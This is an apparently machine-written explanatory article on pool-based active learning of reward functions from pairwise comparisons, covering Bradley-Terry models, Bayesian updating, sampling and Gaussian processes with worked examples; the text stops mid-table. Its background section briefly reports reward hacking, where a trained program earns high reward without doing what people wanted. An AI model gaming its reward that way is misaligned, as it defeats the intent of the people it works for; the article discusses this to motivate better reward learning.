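# Pool-Based Active Learning of Reward Functions from Pairwise Preferences

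## Learning a reward function by asking for comparisons

Pool-based active learning of reward functions is a family of methods for learning what a person wants a machine to do. The person says which of two recorded behaviours is better, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of pairs. From the answers, a program infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state, behaviour or response, with higher numbers meaning more wanted. The learning is *active* because the program estimates before each question which pair's answer would help most, and *pool-based* because it chooses from a fixed set of candidate pairs.

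### Why not write the reward by hand

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "clean" in those terms. A rough reward function often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the person wanted.

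Researchers call this failure reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and a new objective deserves distrust even after extensive testing. The usual remedy is to write a reward, train on it, watch what goes wrong and patch it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this process as slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many domain experts lack. Control engineers face a milder version of the problem. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who is tuning a mobile robot and finds a path "too jittery", or thinks the robot cuts corners too aggressively, but has no formula for either judgement.

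The alternative is to learn the reward from people's judgements, sometimes starting from a hand-written reward or a description of the task. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses preferences to correct a hand-written reward, and it substantially outperformed learning from scratch on reward-hacking benchmarks. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a task description. A guided workflow derives the outcomes that matter, an algorithm selects the terms of the reward, and preference queries then narrow down the weights.

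### What a comparison costs and what it carries

A person could also demonstrate the behaviour to the machine or grade its attempts. Demonstration fails when the machine is hard to control. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the examples of robot arms with many joints and aggressive driving manoeuvres, and add that people also struggle to say how much numerical reward an action deserves. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, starts from the idea that an expert who cannot produce a behaviour may still recognise it. Grading requires a person to apply the same scale to every clip, whereas a comparison needs no scale. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier than scores in some domains and equally useful for learning. Their contractors compared clips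 of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per query on average.

The drawback is that each answer conveys little information. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for these methods, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down. A person's choice between them gives at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the program could already predict the answer with 90% confidence, the answer conveys about 0.47 bits, and any noise reduces how much of that is about the reward. So *n* answers can separate at most 2^*n* candidates. Singling out one reward function among a thousand equally likely ones takes at least ten answers, even if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and the person never makes a mistake. Real reward functions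 have continuous parameters, often many of them, which is why *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls preference learning very inefficient. Answering also takes time. The contractors in the 2017 experiments compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, which took between half an hour and five hours, and a program that wastes fewer questions would reduce that time.

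### Trajectories, weights and beliefs

A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's positions and motor commands while it crosses a room. A *segment* is a short part of a trajectory. A *preference query* is a question about which of two trajectories or segments, A and B, is better.

Many methods assume that the reward is linear in features that the designer has chosen. Bıyık and colleagues write the total reward of a trajectory ξ as

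R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

where Φ(ξ) is a list of numbers that describe the trajectory (features added up over its steps) and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The designer supplies Φ, so learning the reward function comes down to learning w. With a neural network as the reward function the designer no longer has to choose features, at the price of far more unknowns.

The program does not settle on one w at the outset. It starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each candidate before any answers, and moves to a *posterior over reward functions*, the probability it gives to each candidate after the answers so far. Bayes' theorem supplies the step between them:

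new probability of w ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old probability of w.

The program multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This calculation treats answers as independent of one another once w is known. Keeping the whole distribution makes active selection possible, because the program can use the candidates that remain probable to find where its predictions still conflict.

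### The Bradley-Terry model

The update needs a figure for P(answer | query, w), and so a model of how people answer. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model or a close relative of it. Suppose each option has a positive strength, and the chance that a person picks A is A's share of the total strength. Rewards can be negative, so let the strength of an option be exp(bR), which is always positive and grows with the reward. Then

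P(A preferred to B) = exp(bR(A)) / (exp(bR(A)) + exp(bR(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(bR(A)) gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B)))).

The predicted answer to a comparison depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate who will win. Adding 100 to the reward of every option would leave the predicted answers unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. For a linear reward, the difference is w · ψ, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B), so the model represents each query only by its feature difference ψ. Truong uses the same form in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides.

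The parameter b measures how consistent the person's answers are. At b = 0 the person chooses at random. With a reward difference of 1, the person picks the better option about 52% of the time at b = 0.1, 73% at b = 1 and 99.3% at b = 5. The same parameter controls how far one answer moves the posterior. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely, one with A ahead by 1 and the other with B ahead by 1. If the person picks A, the first candidate's probability rises to 73% at b = 1 and to 99.3% at b = 5. Setting b too high therefore lets one mistaken answer nearly eliminate the true reward function, while setting it too low makes the method ask extra queries to confirm what the answers already showed. The formula contains b and R only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving b changes no prediction, and a method has to fix either b or the scale of R by convention.

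The model also implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues doubt this and assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people become unreliable again when the two options are too unlike each other to compare. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sets b separately for each query, to encode which features the person will probably attend to.

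### Three settings for active learning

Active learning, the wider field to which these methods belong, rests on the hypothesis that a learner will perform better with less training data if it chooses that data itself. Researchers test this by comparing the learner with a *random baseline*, which is the same learner given the same number of queries, drawn uniformly from the pool. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the example of a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labelled posts, its accuracy was 81% with selected posts and 73% with random ones. Settles also distinguishes the three main settings in which a learner can make queries.

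In pool-based active learning, the learner has a large collection of unlabelled items, scores all of them (or a sample, if there are too many) and asks about the highest-scoring ones. For reward learning, the collection can be recorded behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, point out that the program then only has to replay old segments to the person, with no simulator and no risky new runs on a physical robot. However, the learner can only ask about behaviour that is in the collection.

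In stream-based selection, items arrive one at a time, and the learner either asks about each one or discards it. This suits devices with little memory or processing power, but the learner can't compare each item with all the others before deciding.

The learner can construct its own queries instead of choosing them from a pool. This avoids scoring the pool, which Nadagouda and colleagues regard as a computational bottleneck, and can produce a more informative pair than any in the data. However, the constructed queries may be meaningless. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang had a learner generate images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. To generate trajectories that are physically possible, the learner also needs a model of how the machine moves.

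In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) learned a controller's objective both by choosing queries from a pool and by constructing them. In simulations of a system of oscillating masses, both methods matched the stated preferences better than random sampling did, with fewer queries.

Researchers developed the parts of this method over several decades. Statisticians studied how to choose which experiments to run, a field called optimal experimental design. In computer science, Settles traces constructed queries to Angluin in 1988, the streaming setting to Cohn and colleagues in 1994, and the pool-based setting to Lewis and Gale, who used it the same year to classify text. In 2012 Wilson and colleagues applied active selection to preferences between short trajectories, though they inferred a policy rather than a reward function.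 In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues learned reward functions for simulated driving from constructed queries, and Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-chosen features with neural networks. In 2023 Shin and colleagues drew every query from a fixed set of recordings and trained the policy on the same set.

### The loop

Put together, pool-based learning of a reward function runs as follows.

1. Build the pool. Collect recorded behaviour, cut it into segments and pair the segments into candidate queries.
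2. Fit an initial distribution over reward functions, from a prior alone or from a few answered queries.
3. Score the candidates with an *acquisition function*, a formula that estimates from the current distribution how useful each answer would be.
4. Ask the person the query with the highest score.
5. Update the distribution with the answer, and take the query out of the pool.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the *query budget*, the number of queries the learner may have answered, runs out.
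7. Use the result, usually by training a policy to collect the learned reward.

Published algorithms differ in how they start and how many questions they choose per round. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) begins with a small set of labelled queries and then asks one question at a time until it reaches its query budget, while El Hasnaouy and colleagues take several top-scoring pairs per round. Step 3 normally plans only one question ahead. An optimal plan for the whole sequence of questions would be better, but Bıyık and colleagues note that finding one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in general. The random baseline replaces step 3 with a uniform draw and keeps the other steps the same.

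### A running example

A robot has to cross a room with furniture in it. Its reward for a crossing is

R = w1 × speed + w2 × clearance,

where clearance is the distance it keeps from obstacles and both features are in standardised units. The designer considers three weight vectors. Under (1, 0) the person cares only about speed, under (0, 1) only about clearance, and under (1, 0.5) about both, with a unit of speed worth two of clearance. Each has a prior probability of one third. The consistency parameter b is 1.

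The pool has three queries. For each query, the table gives the feature difference, A minus B, and the reward difference, R(A) − R(B), under each weight vector.

| Query | Feature difference (speed, clearance) | Under (1, 0) | Under (0, 1) | Under (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A is much faster and passes much closer to the furniture | (2, −2) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2: A is slightly faster and passes slightly closer | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
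| 3: A is much faster and also keeps much further away | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns each entry into the probability that the person picks A. For query 1 under (1, 0), that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. Three equally likely candidates carry log2(3), or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. An answer gives at most 1 bit, so one answer can't guarantee finding the right weights, even if the person never makes a mistake.

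## Building the pool of candidate queries

The designer builds the pool before the first question, and its contents limit what any later question can teach.

### From recordings to pairs

The designer cuts each recorded trajectory into segments, usually of equal length. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) cuts without overlap, which would turn a 200-step trajectory into 8 segments of 25 steps. If a segment may begin at any step, the same trajectory gives 176 segments, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours.

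A set of N segments contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 segments give 499,500 pairs and 2,000 give 1,999,000. For a simulated cart-pole task, Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps. Cutting those into non-overlapping 25-step segments would give 8,000 segments and almost 32 million pairs.

Some designers rule out most of these pairs. El Hasnaouy and colleagues, who want a controller to bring a system to rest, only compare trajectories with the same starting state, because a trajectory that starts at rest and stays there beats even the best recovery from a bad start. The person's choice between those two gives no information about how good the recovery was. Under this rule, 1,000 trajectories, ten from each of 100 starting states, give 4,500 pairs. Comparing different starting states is less of a problem when the aim is to learn a reward for individual states, because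 the learner then has to find out that states near the target are better. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their simulations to chosen states, so their segments generally started in different states. They acknowledge that this makes the answers harder to interpret, but their method still worked.

### Searching a pool that is too large to score

Shin and colleagues draw random pairs from the recordings, score them and ask about the best. One pair's score doesn't depend on another's, so a graphics processor can compute many at once. The program can also compute each segment's total reward once under each reward model, so that comparing two segments takes only a subtraction. With 1,000 segments and the seven reward models that Shin and colleagues trained, scoring every possible pair then requires 7,000 totals instead of about 7 million.

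The search can stop at any time, because the program keeps the best pair found so far. Stopping early usually makes the result only slightly worse. If the program draws n pairs from a large pool, the chance that at least one belongs to the best 1% is 1 − 0.99^n, or 63% for 100 draws and 95% for 300, however large the pool is. A small sample can still miss a rare pair that is far better than all the others.

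A small pool gives active selection fewer queries to choose from. In a user study by Shin and colleagues with 100 queries per person, active selection did no better on average than random selection. With language models, the pool can grow during training because the model can generate new responses.

### How long a segment should be

A preference between two segments of L steps gives information only about the difference between their summed rewards. Suppose a ten-second clip shows a robot crossing a room well except for scraping a chair halfway, and the person prefers another clip. The learner can't determine from that answer which moment made the clip worse, so it needs more answers. A one-second clip of the scrape would remove this ambiguity, but a one-second clip of a turn may not show whether the robot is avoiding a chair or is lost.

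The Bradley-Terry model also predicts that short segments are harder to judge. If A is better by 0.1 per step and b is 1, the person picks A 62% of the time after 5 steps and 92% after 25, because the difference adds up.

Short segments give more answers for the same viewing time. A person who watches 200 steps can compare one pair of 100-step segments, which gives at most one bit of information, or four pairs of 25-step segments, which give at most four. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time. They also found that shortening clips to single states saved people little time per comparison and made each answer much less helpful.

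Assmus and colleagues derive an error bound for their method that gets worse when segments are too short or too long, and a small experiment with different lengths was consistent with this. Their method trains a policy without learning a reward function, so the bound doesn't give the best length for reward learning. They also note that people tend to prefer a segment in which the robot is approaching its goal to one in which it is moving away, even if the average distance is the same. However the segments are cut, a sum of rewards within a segment can miss this preference, because the preference depends on what the person expects to happen next.

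*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested segments of 1 to 20 steps with computer-generated answers. Longer segments improved the learned reward clearly in one test, slightly in others and not at all in another. Computer-generated answers can't show whether people find long segments confusing. In practice, designers compromise on length. *PAWS* (2026), for example, uses a fixed length short enough for consistent comparison and long enough to show behaviour that unfolds over time.

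### What the pool cannot teach

In the running example, suppose the robot kept the same distance from the furniture in every recording. Every feature difference then has the form (d, 0), and the reward difference is w1 × d, so the prediction does not depend on w2. If the prior treats w1 and w2 as independent, no answer changes the belief about w2.

In the example with three candidates, a person shown a pair with difference (2, 0) picks A 88% of the time under (1, 0), 50% under (0, 1) and 88% under (1, 0.5). If the person picks A, the candidates' probabilities become 39%, 22% and 39%. Further answers can eliminate (0, 1), because it has a different w1. But (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) have the same w1, so the learner can never separate them, however many questions it asks and however well it selects them.

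Two weight vectors that differ by v predict the same answer to a query if v · ψ = 0, where ψ is the query's feature difference. If this holds for every ψ in the pool, no set of answers can distinguish the two vectors. Queries 1 and 2 of the running example have the differences (2, −2) and (0.1, −0.1), which point in the same direction. Answers to such queries depend only on w1 − w2, so they can't distinguish (1, 0) from (1.5, 0.5). Query 3 supplies the missing direction because its difference is (3, 3), which makes its answer depend on w1 + w2.

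Comparisons between segments of equal length L also can't reveal a constant c added to the reward of every step, because it raises both totals by cL. The constant matters when a policy affects how long a task lasts. An extra −1 per step encourages a robot to leave the room quickly, and an extra +1 encourages it to stay. Christiano and colleagues normalise their learned rewards to a mean of zero, which fixes the constant by convention. Comparing segments of different lengths can provide evidence about it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), 72 of the 500 pairs include a segment that ends early. Earlier work on the same simulated delivery task had found such segments essential for learning a reward function when preferences are modelled by summed reward.

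The pool has to contain behaviours that, together, differ in every part of the reward that matters. It does not have to contain the behaviour that the person wants. Shin and colleagues, for example, used recordings with no complete circuit to teach a simulated robot to circle a maze.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove this as a theorem in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. They assume nonnegative weights that sum to one, and ask what a learner can infer from pairs it did not choose. If every pair resembles query 3, with A ahead on every feature, and people make no mistakes, the answer is always A, whatever the weights. The learner can then predict every answer without learning anything about the weights, so accuracy on held-out pairs from the same pool is weak evidence that it has found the right reward.

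Noise can help here if it follows a known model. Under the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1, a person picks A in query 3 about 95.3% of the time if the weights are (1, 0), and 98.9% if they are (1, 0.5). Enough answers would reveal which rate is correct. This only works if the noise model is right, since a few careless answers could explain the whole difference.

For Bradley-Terry answers, Ge and colleagues build on an earlier result that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(m/n), with m features and n answers. The guarantee requires the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ψψᵀ over the pairs to stay above zero, which means the differences within pairs must together cover every direction of feature space. If the two options in every pair have the same clearance, that eigenvalue is zero and the guarantee does not hold.

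### Fixed pools and constructed queries

A learner that constructs its own queries can fill such a gap. In the equal-clearance example, it would ask about two crossings at the same speed, one close to the furniture and one far away. But someone has to produce the close crossing, on the real robot or in an accurate simulator. A fixed pool needs neither, and it contains only behavior the machine has already performed.

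Ge and colleagues show that, in theory, a learner that can construct any pair it wants can find the weights by binary search if people make no mistakes. It chooses each pair so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining range along one axis. The number of questions grows in proportion to m log(√m/ε), where m is the number of features and ε is the permitted distance from the true weights. With five features and ε = 0.1, the learner needs at most 16 questions if each answer rules out exactly half of the range.

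If people make mistakes, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The number of repeats grows as 1/(p − 1/2)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the two options differ by only ε/√(m − 1) in reward. In the same example with b = 1, p is about 51.25% and this factor is 6,400. For Bradley-Terry answers, the formulas do not support Ge and colleagues' conclusion that their bound is much better than the one for pairs the learner did not choose. The factor grows in proportion to m/ε², and so does the number of answers needed from a pool that varies in every direction. The theory supports constructed queries strongly when the pool has gaps or the answers are reliable, but only weakly when the pool is varied and the answers are noisy.

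The theory also assumes that the learner can find real options with the features it needs. This is easy if the features are a linear function of the options. For a robot, the learner must find a physically possible trajectory with the required speed and clearance.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues compared the two approaches on their oscillating masses, three objects connected by springs, with forces that push the outer two. A controller repeatedly chooses the pushes for the next 30 steps that minimise an objective, then applies only the first. The task is to learn that objective from comparisons. They used a fixed rule instead of a person to decide each comparison. The trajectory that settled sooner won, and ties went to the one with the smaller maximum push.

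Ten controllers with random objectives generated the trajectories. The learner began with 20 labelled pairs and could query 20 more. The pool-based strategy chose from 280 pairs, scoring each by how close its predicted answer was to 50%, multiplied by a measure of difference. This measure combined the pair's distance from the nearest labelled pair with the distance between its own two trajectories. Without the distance between the two trajectories, the learner tends to choose nearly identical ones, because their predicted answer is always close to 50%. The construction strategy chose a starting state far from earlier ones, simulated the current learned controller and a randomly chosen alternative from that state, and asked which was better.

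The table compares both strategies with a controller trained on all 300 labels, over 200 new starting states.

| Training data | Labelled pairs | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Preferred to the 300-label controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | – |
| Selected from the pool | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Constructed | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

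Forty well-chosen labels did about as well as 300. The constructed queries had no clear advantage, and 61 of their 98 wins came from the tie-break on pushes. This is a limited test of construction, though, because the strategy did not look for pairs whose answers were uncertain. The budget is also less strict than it appears, because in every round the program fitted the objective twice and kept the version with the better worst-case settling time. A real person would have to make another comparison to choose between the two versions. A person would also make mistakes, while the rule never did.

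### A pool of reward functions

The options in a query can also be candidate reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a program that buys flights. She penalises high prices and stopovers but forgets overnight flights, because the program never chose one during training. A query could offer her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One leads the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

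Alice judges a reward function by the behaviour it produces. The model gives each option a strength of exp(b × expected true reward of its behaviour), which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model. The pool contained 100 reward functions, and the program computed the behaviour of each in advance so that it did not have to plan between queries. A query could offer more than two options. There are about 75 million ways to choose five from 100, so the program added one option at a time, always choosing the one that most increased the expected information. This needed about 500 evaluations per query and worked as well as a search through 10,000 random queries.

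Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and on navigation in a small grid, with 20 features and 20 queries in each. Selected queries led to much better decisions in new environments than random queries, and the gap widened with more queries. They suggest that a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains late in the process. They also tried queries in which the designer sets the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed.

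They argue that reward functions form a smaller, more orderly space to search than trajectories, and that behaviour which is optimal for some reward is easier to understand than random behaviour. But the method needs an environment to work out the behaviour each reward function would produce, so it loses one advantage of replaying recordings. Like a pool of trajectories, it also can't reveal preferences about features that never vary in the training environment. If no flight there leaves overnight, every candidate produces the same choice with or without an overnight penalty, so Alice's answers can't reveal the penalty's weight. All the answers in these tests came from a simulated designer, so the tests don't show whether real designers can judge such options reliably.

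## Updating a distribution over linear and Gaussian process reward functions

After each answer, the program could keep the whole posterior over reward functions or only the function that best explains the answers so far. Keeping the whole posterior takes more computation but shows how uncertain the reward function still is.

### Two answers that contradict each other

In the running example, the three weight vectors each start with probability one third. In query 1, A is much faster but passes much closer to the furniture, and the person picks A. A person with weights (1, 0) would pick A 88.1% of the time, one with (0, 1) 11.9% and one with (1, 0.5) 73.1%. The program multiplies each figure by one third. The products add up to about 0.577, which is the probability the program gave to answer A beforehand. Dividing each product by 0.577 gives the new probabilities, which sum to one.

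Now suppose another pair in the pool has the same feature difference, (2, −2), and this time the person picks B.

| Weights | Before | After A | After A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 33.3% | 50.9% | 25.8% |
| (0, 1) | 33.3% | 6.9% | 25.8% |
| (1, 0.5) | 33.3% | 42.2% | 48.4% |

Together, the two answers raise the probability of (1, 0.5). The options are closer in reward under those weights, so a split is more likely. A person with those weights answers A and then B 19.7% of the time, against 10.5% for either of the others.

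A program that treated every answer as certain would have eliminated (0, 1) after the first answer and the other two after the second, leaving no candidates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no probability reaches zero, so later answers can always raise a candidate's probability again. If the person judges ten such pairs and picks A seven times, the final probabilities are 76% for (1, 0.5), 24% for (1, 0) and about one in 12,000 for (0, 1). The order of the answers doesn't matter, because the program only multiplies.

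If b is set too high, one mistaken answer can still skew the distribution. At b = 5, the same two contradictory answers would give (1, 0.5) a probability of 98.7%, because a person that consistent would almost never contradict themselves if the gap were wider.

### What a single estimate leaves out

After the first answer, the most probable weights are (1, 0), which give clearance no value. Suppose the robot must then choose between a fast crossing that passes close to the furniture, with features (1, −1), and a slightly slower one at an average distance, with features (0.8, 0). The fast crossing has the higher reward under (1, 0), 1 to 0.8, but the slower one has the higher average reward over the posterior, 0.74 to 0.65, because weights that give clearance a positive value still have 49% of the probability.

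With a linear reward, this average equals the reward under the average weights, here (0.93, 0.28), so that single estimate is enough to find a policy that maximises expected reward. A cautious policy might instead rank the crossings by their lowest reward under any candidate, which is −1 for the fast crossing and 0 for the slower one. These minimums can't be computed from the average weights alone. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) argues more generally that inferring only a point estimate rules out rigorous analysis of safety and uncertainty.

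Relying on a single estimate can also make a useful query look pointless. Suppose two crossings have the same speed, but A has two more units of clearance. Under (1, 0) alone, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50%, which suggests no preference. The other two candidates predict 88% and 73%, so the person's answer would help distinguish among the three.

### Sampling continuous weights

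In practice, the weights w are continuous, and the posterior has no closed form. The program can multiply the prior by the probability of each answer for any one w, but normalizing the result requires an integral over all possible w that can't be computed exactly. Approximating this integral on a grid with 100 values per weight would take 10,000 points for two weights and 10^20 for ten.

The usual solution is to draw a sample of weight vectors in which each region appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Averages over the sample then approximate averages over the posterior. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* produces such a sample by a random walk. Its simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, works as follows.

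1. Start at any w.
2. Propose a new point w′ by adding a small random step.
3. Score both points by multiplying the prior by the probability of all the answers so far, and compute the ratio of the score of w′ to the score of w.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current point, whether or not it has changed, and return to step 2.

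The unknown total would divide both scores, so it cancels out of the ratio. After answer A in the running example, the program would accept a proposed move from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) 83% of the time and one from (1, 0) to (0, 1) 13.5% of the time. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Early points still depend on where the walk began, and consecutive points are nearly identical, so programs often discard the first few thousand points and keep only some of the rest. Step size also matters, because tiny steps explore slowly and the program rejects most large ones.

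The walk also needs a limit on the size of the weights. Multiplying w by ten leaves every preference unchanged but makes the predicted answers more certain. If some w agrees with every answer so far, larger multiples of it fit the answers even better, so under a flat prior the walk would drift outwards forever. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) therefore restrict w to a length of at most 1 in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

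This restriction also limits how consistent the model can assume the person's answers are. With w no longer than 1, the reward difference w · ψ can't exceed the length of ψ. At b = 1, the probability of either answer therefore can't exceed 94% on query 1, or about 54% on query 2, for any candidate w. The designer has to account for this limit when choosing the units of the features, or b.

To speed up sampling, Biyik and colleagues use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which tunes its steps to the points it has already visited. They also replace the Bradley-Terry probability with min(1, exp(w · ψ)) when the person picks A, and with min(1, exp(−w · ψ)) when the person picks B. Every candidate that scores the chosen option higher then gets 1, regardless of the margin. In the running example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) both have 46.8% after the first answer, then 21% and 58% after the contradictory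 second answer, so the approximation loses some detail but keeps the general pattern. Both the approximation and the exact Bradley-Terry probability are log-concave in w, so neither can give the posterior several separate peaks for the walk to get stuck on. The approximation therefore probably helps only by reducing arithmetic. Sadigh and colleagues had already used a log-concave distribution over continuous weights in 2017, and bounded the number of iterations their method needs to converge.

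Each answer changes the posterior, so the program must rerun the walk and then search for the next query while the person waits. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in Palan and colleagues' user study raised concerns about speed, though the method in that study also constructed each query from scratch. To save time, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a Stanford doctoral thesis, first changes the sampler.

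The program can save computation by keeping the old sample and multiplying the weight of each point by the probability of the new answer, as with the three candidates above. But an answer that carries a full bit of information leaves only about half the points useful, so ten such answers reduce 1,000 points to about one, and the program must then draw a new sample.

A better prior also reduces the number of questions needed. The software library by Bıyık and colleagues lets the designer improve the prior with demonstrations, by multiplying it by the probability of each demonstration given w. They cite a proof that using demonstrations first and actively chosen comparisons afterwards is optimal. They describe the linear reward as a common assumption that keeps Bayesian learning tractable.

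### Gaussian process rewards

A linear reward can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. Suppose a robot plays mini-golf, and the reward's features are the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme, such as the fastest shot furthest to the right, even if the person's favourite target is in the middle. The designer could add features such as the distance to each target, but would have to know in advance what matters.

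Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replace the weights with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of trajectories, it treats their rewards as draws from a joint normal distribution. The mean is zero before any answers, and a formula called the *kernel* gives the covariance between the rewards of any two trajectories. The standard choice is

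k(x, y) = exp(−θ‖x − y‖²),

where x and y are the trajectories' features and θ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At θ = 1, two shots at a distance of 0.1 have a covariance of 0.99, at a distance of 1 it is 0.37, and at a distance of 3 it is 0.0001. An answer about one shot therefore changes the estimates for similar shots and has almost no effect on distant ones. This lets the reward rise and fall in any pattern, but the program has to gather evidence in each region separately.

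Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons, so Bıyık and colleagues choose an arbitrary reference point z and fix its reward at zero. They do this by subtracting exp(−θ‖x − z‖² − θ‖y − z‖²) from the kernel. When x is the reference point, this term equals the original kernel, so the covariance is zero. The kernel also sets the typical size of the rewards, so this method doesn't need a separate rule for the length of the weights.

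For the answers they use a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, the probit model:

P(A preferred to B) = F((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ measures the noise. At σ = 1, a reward difference of 1 gives 76% and a difference of 2 gives 92%, close to the 73% and 88% of the Bradley-Terry model at b = 1.

Multiplying a normal prior by these probabilities gives a posterior that is no longer normal. The *Laplace approximation* replaces this posterior with the normal distribution that fits best around its peak. The program searches for the most probable rewards given the answers and uses them as the new mean. It then computes the new covariance from the curvature of the log posterior at that point. Sharper curvature means the answers determine the rewards more precisely, so the new variance is smaller. The new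 covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where K is the prior covariance matrix and W is the curvature that the answers contribute.

If two shots, A and B, are so different that the kernel treats their rewards as independent, each with variance 1, then before any answer the reward of A minus the reward of B has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. If the person picks A and σ = 1, the Laplace approximation gives a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 1.15. The exact values are 0.80 and 1.17. Bıyık and colleagues mention a more accurate alternative, expectation propagation, but choose Laplace because it is faster.

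### Simulations and a game of mini-golf

The 2020 experiments used two simulations. Driver has four features describing a car's trajectory, and Tosser, in which a robot throws an object into a basket, has two features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a swimming robot with ten features taken directly from its states and actions. A simulated person with a hidden reward gave noisy answers to up to 200 queries, and each learning experiment ran five times.

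When the hidden reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the hidden reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, as expected. The more flexible Gaussian process caught up in the tasks with two or four features (Driver and Tosser), but it was still behind after 200 queries in Swimmer, which has ten.

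Queries chosen for their expected information about the reward led to much faster learning than random queries in all three simulations, but this result depends on how the test set was built. Most trajectories in the pool were dull because the actions were random, so the car shuffled back and forth or the throwing robot missed the object. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested on trajectories that were all at least a minimum distance apart. They warn that with a very large test set, random selection would look as good as active selection or better, because most of the test trajectories would be dull, as in the pool. They chose the diverse set because they want the reward to be right everywhere. A designer who only needs predictions for typical trajectories would benefit less from active selection.

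The mini-golf study used a real robot arm and ten people aged 19 to 28. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order, with 15 from each of three methods and five random pairs for testing. Afterwards, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

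| Reward model and selection | Accuracy on test pairs | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear, active | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

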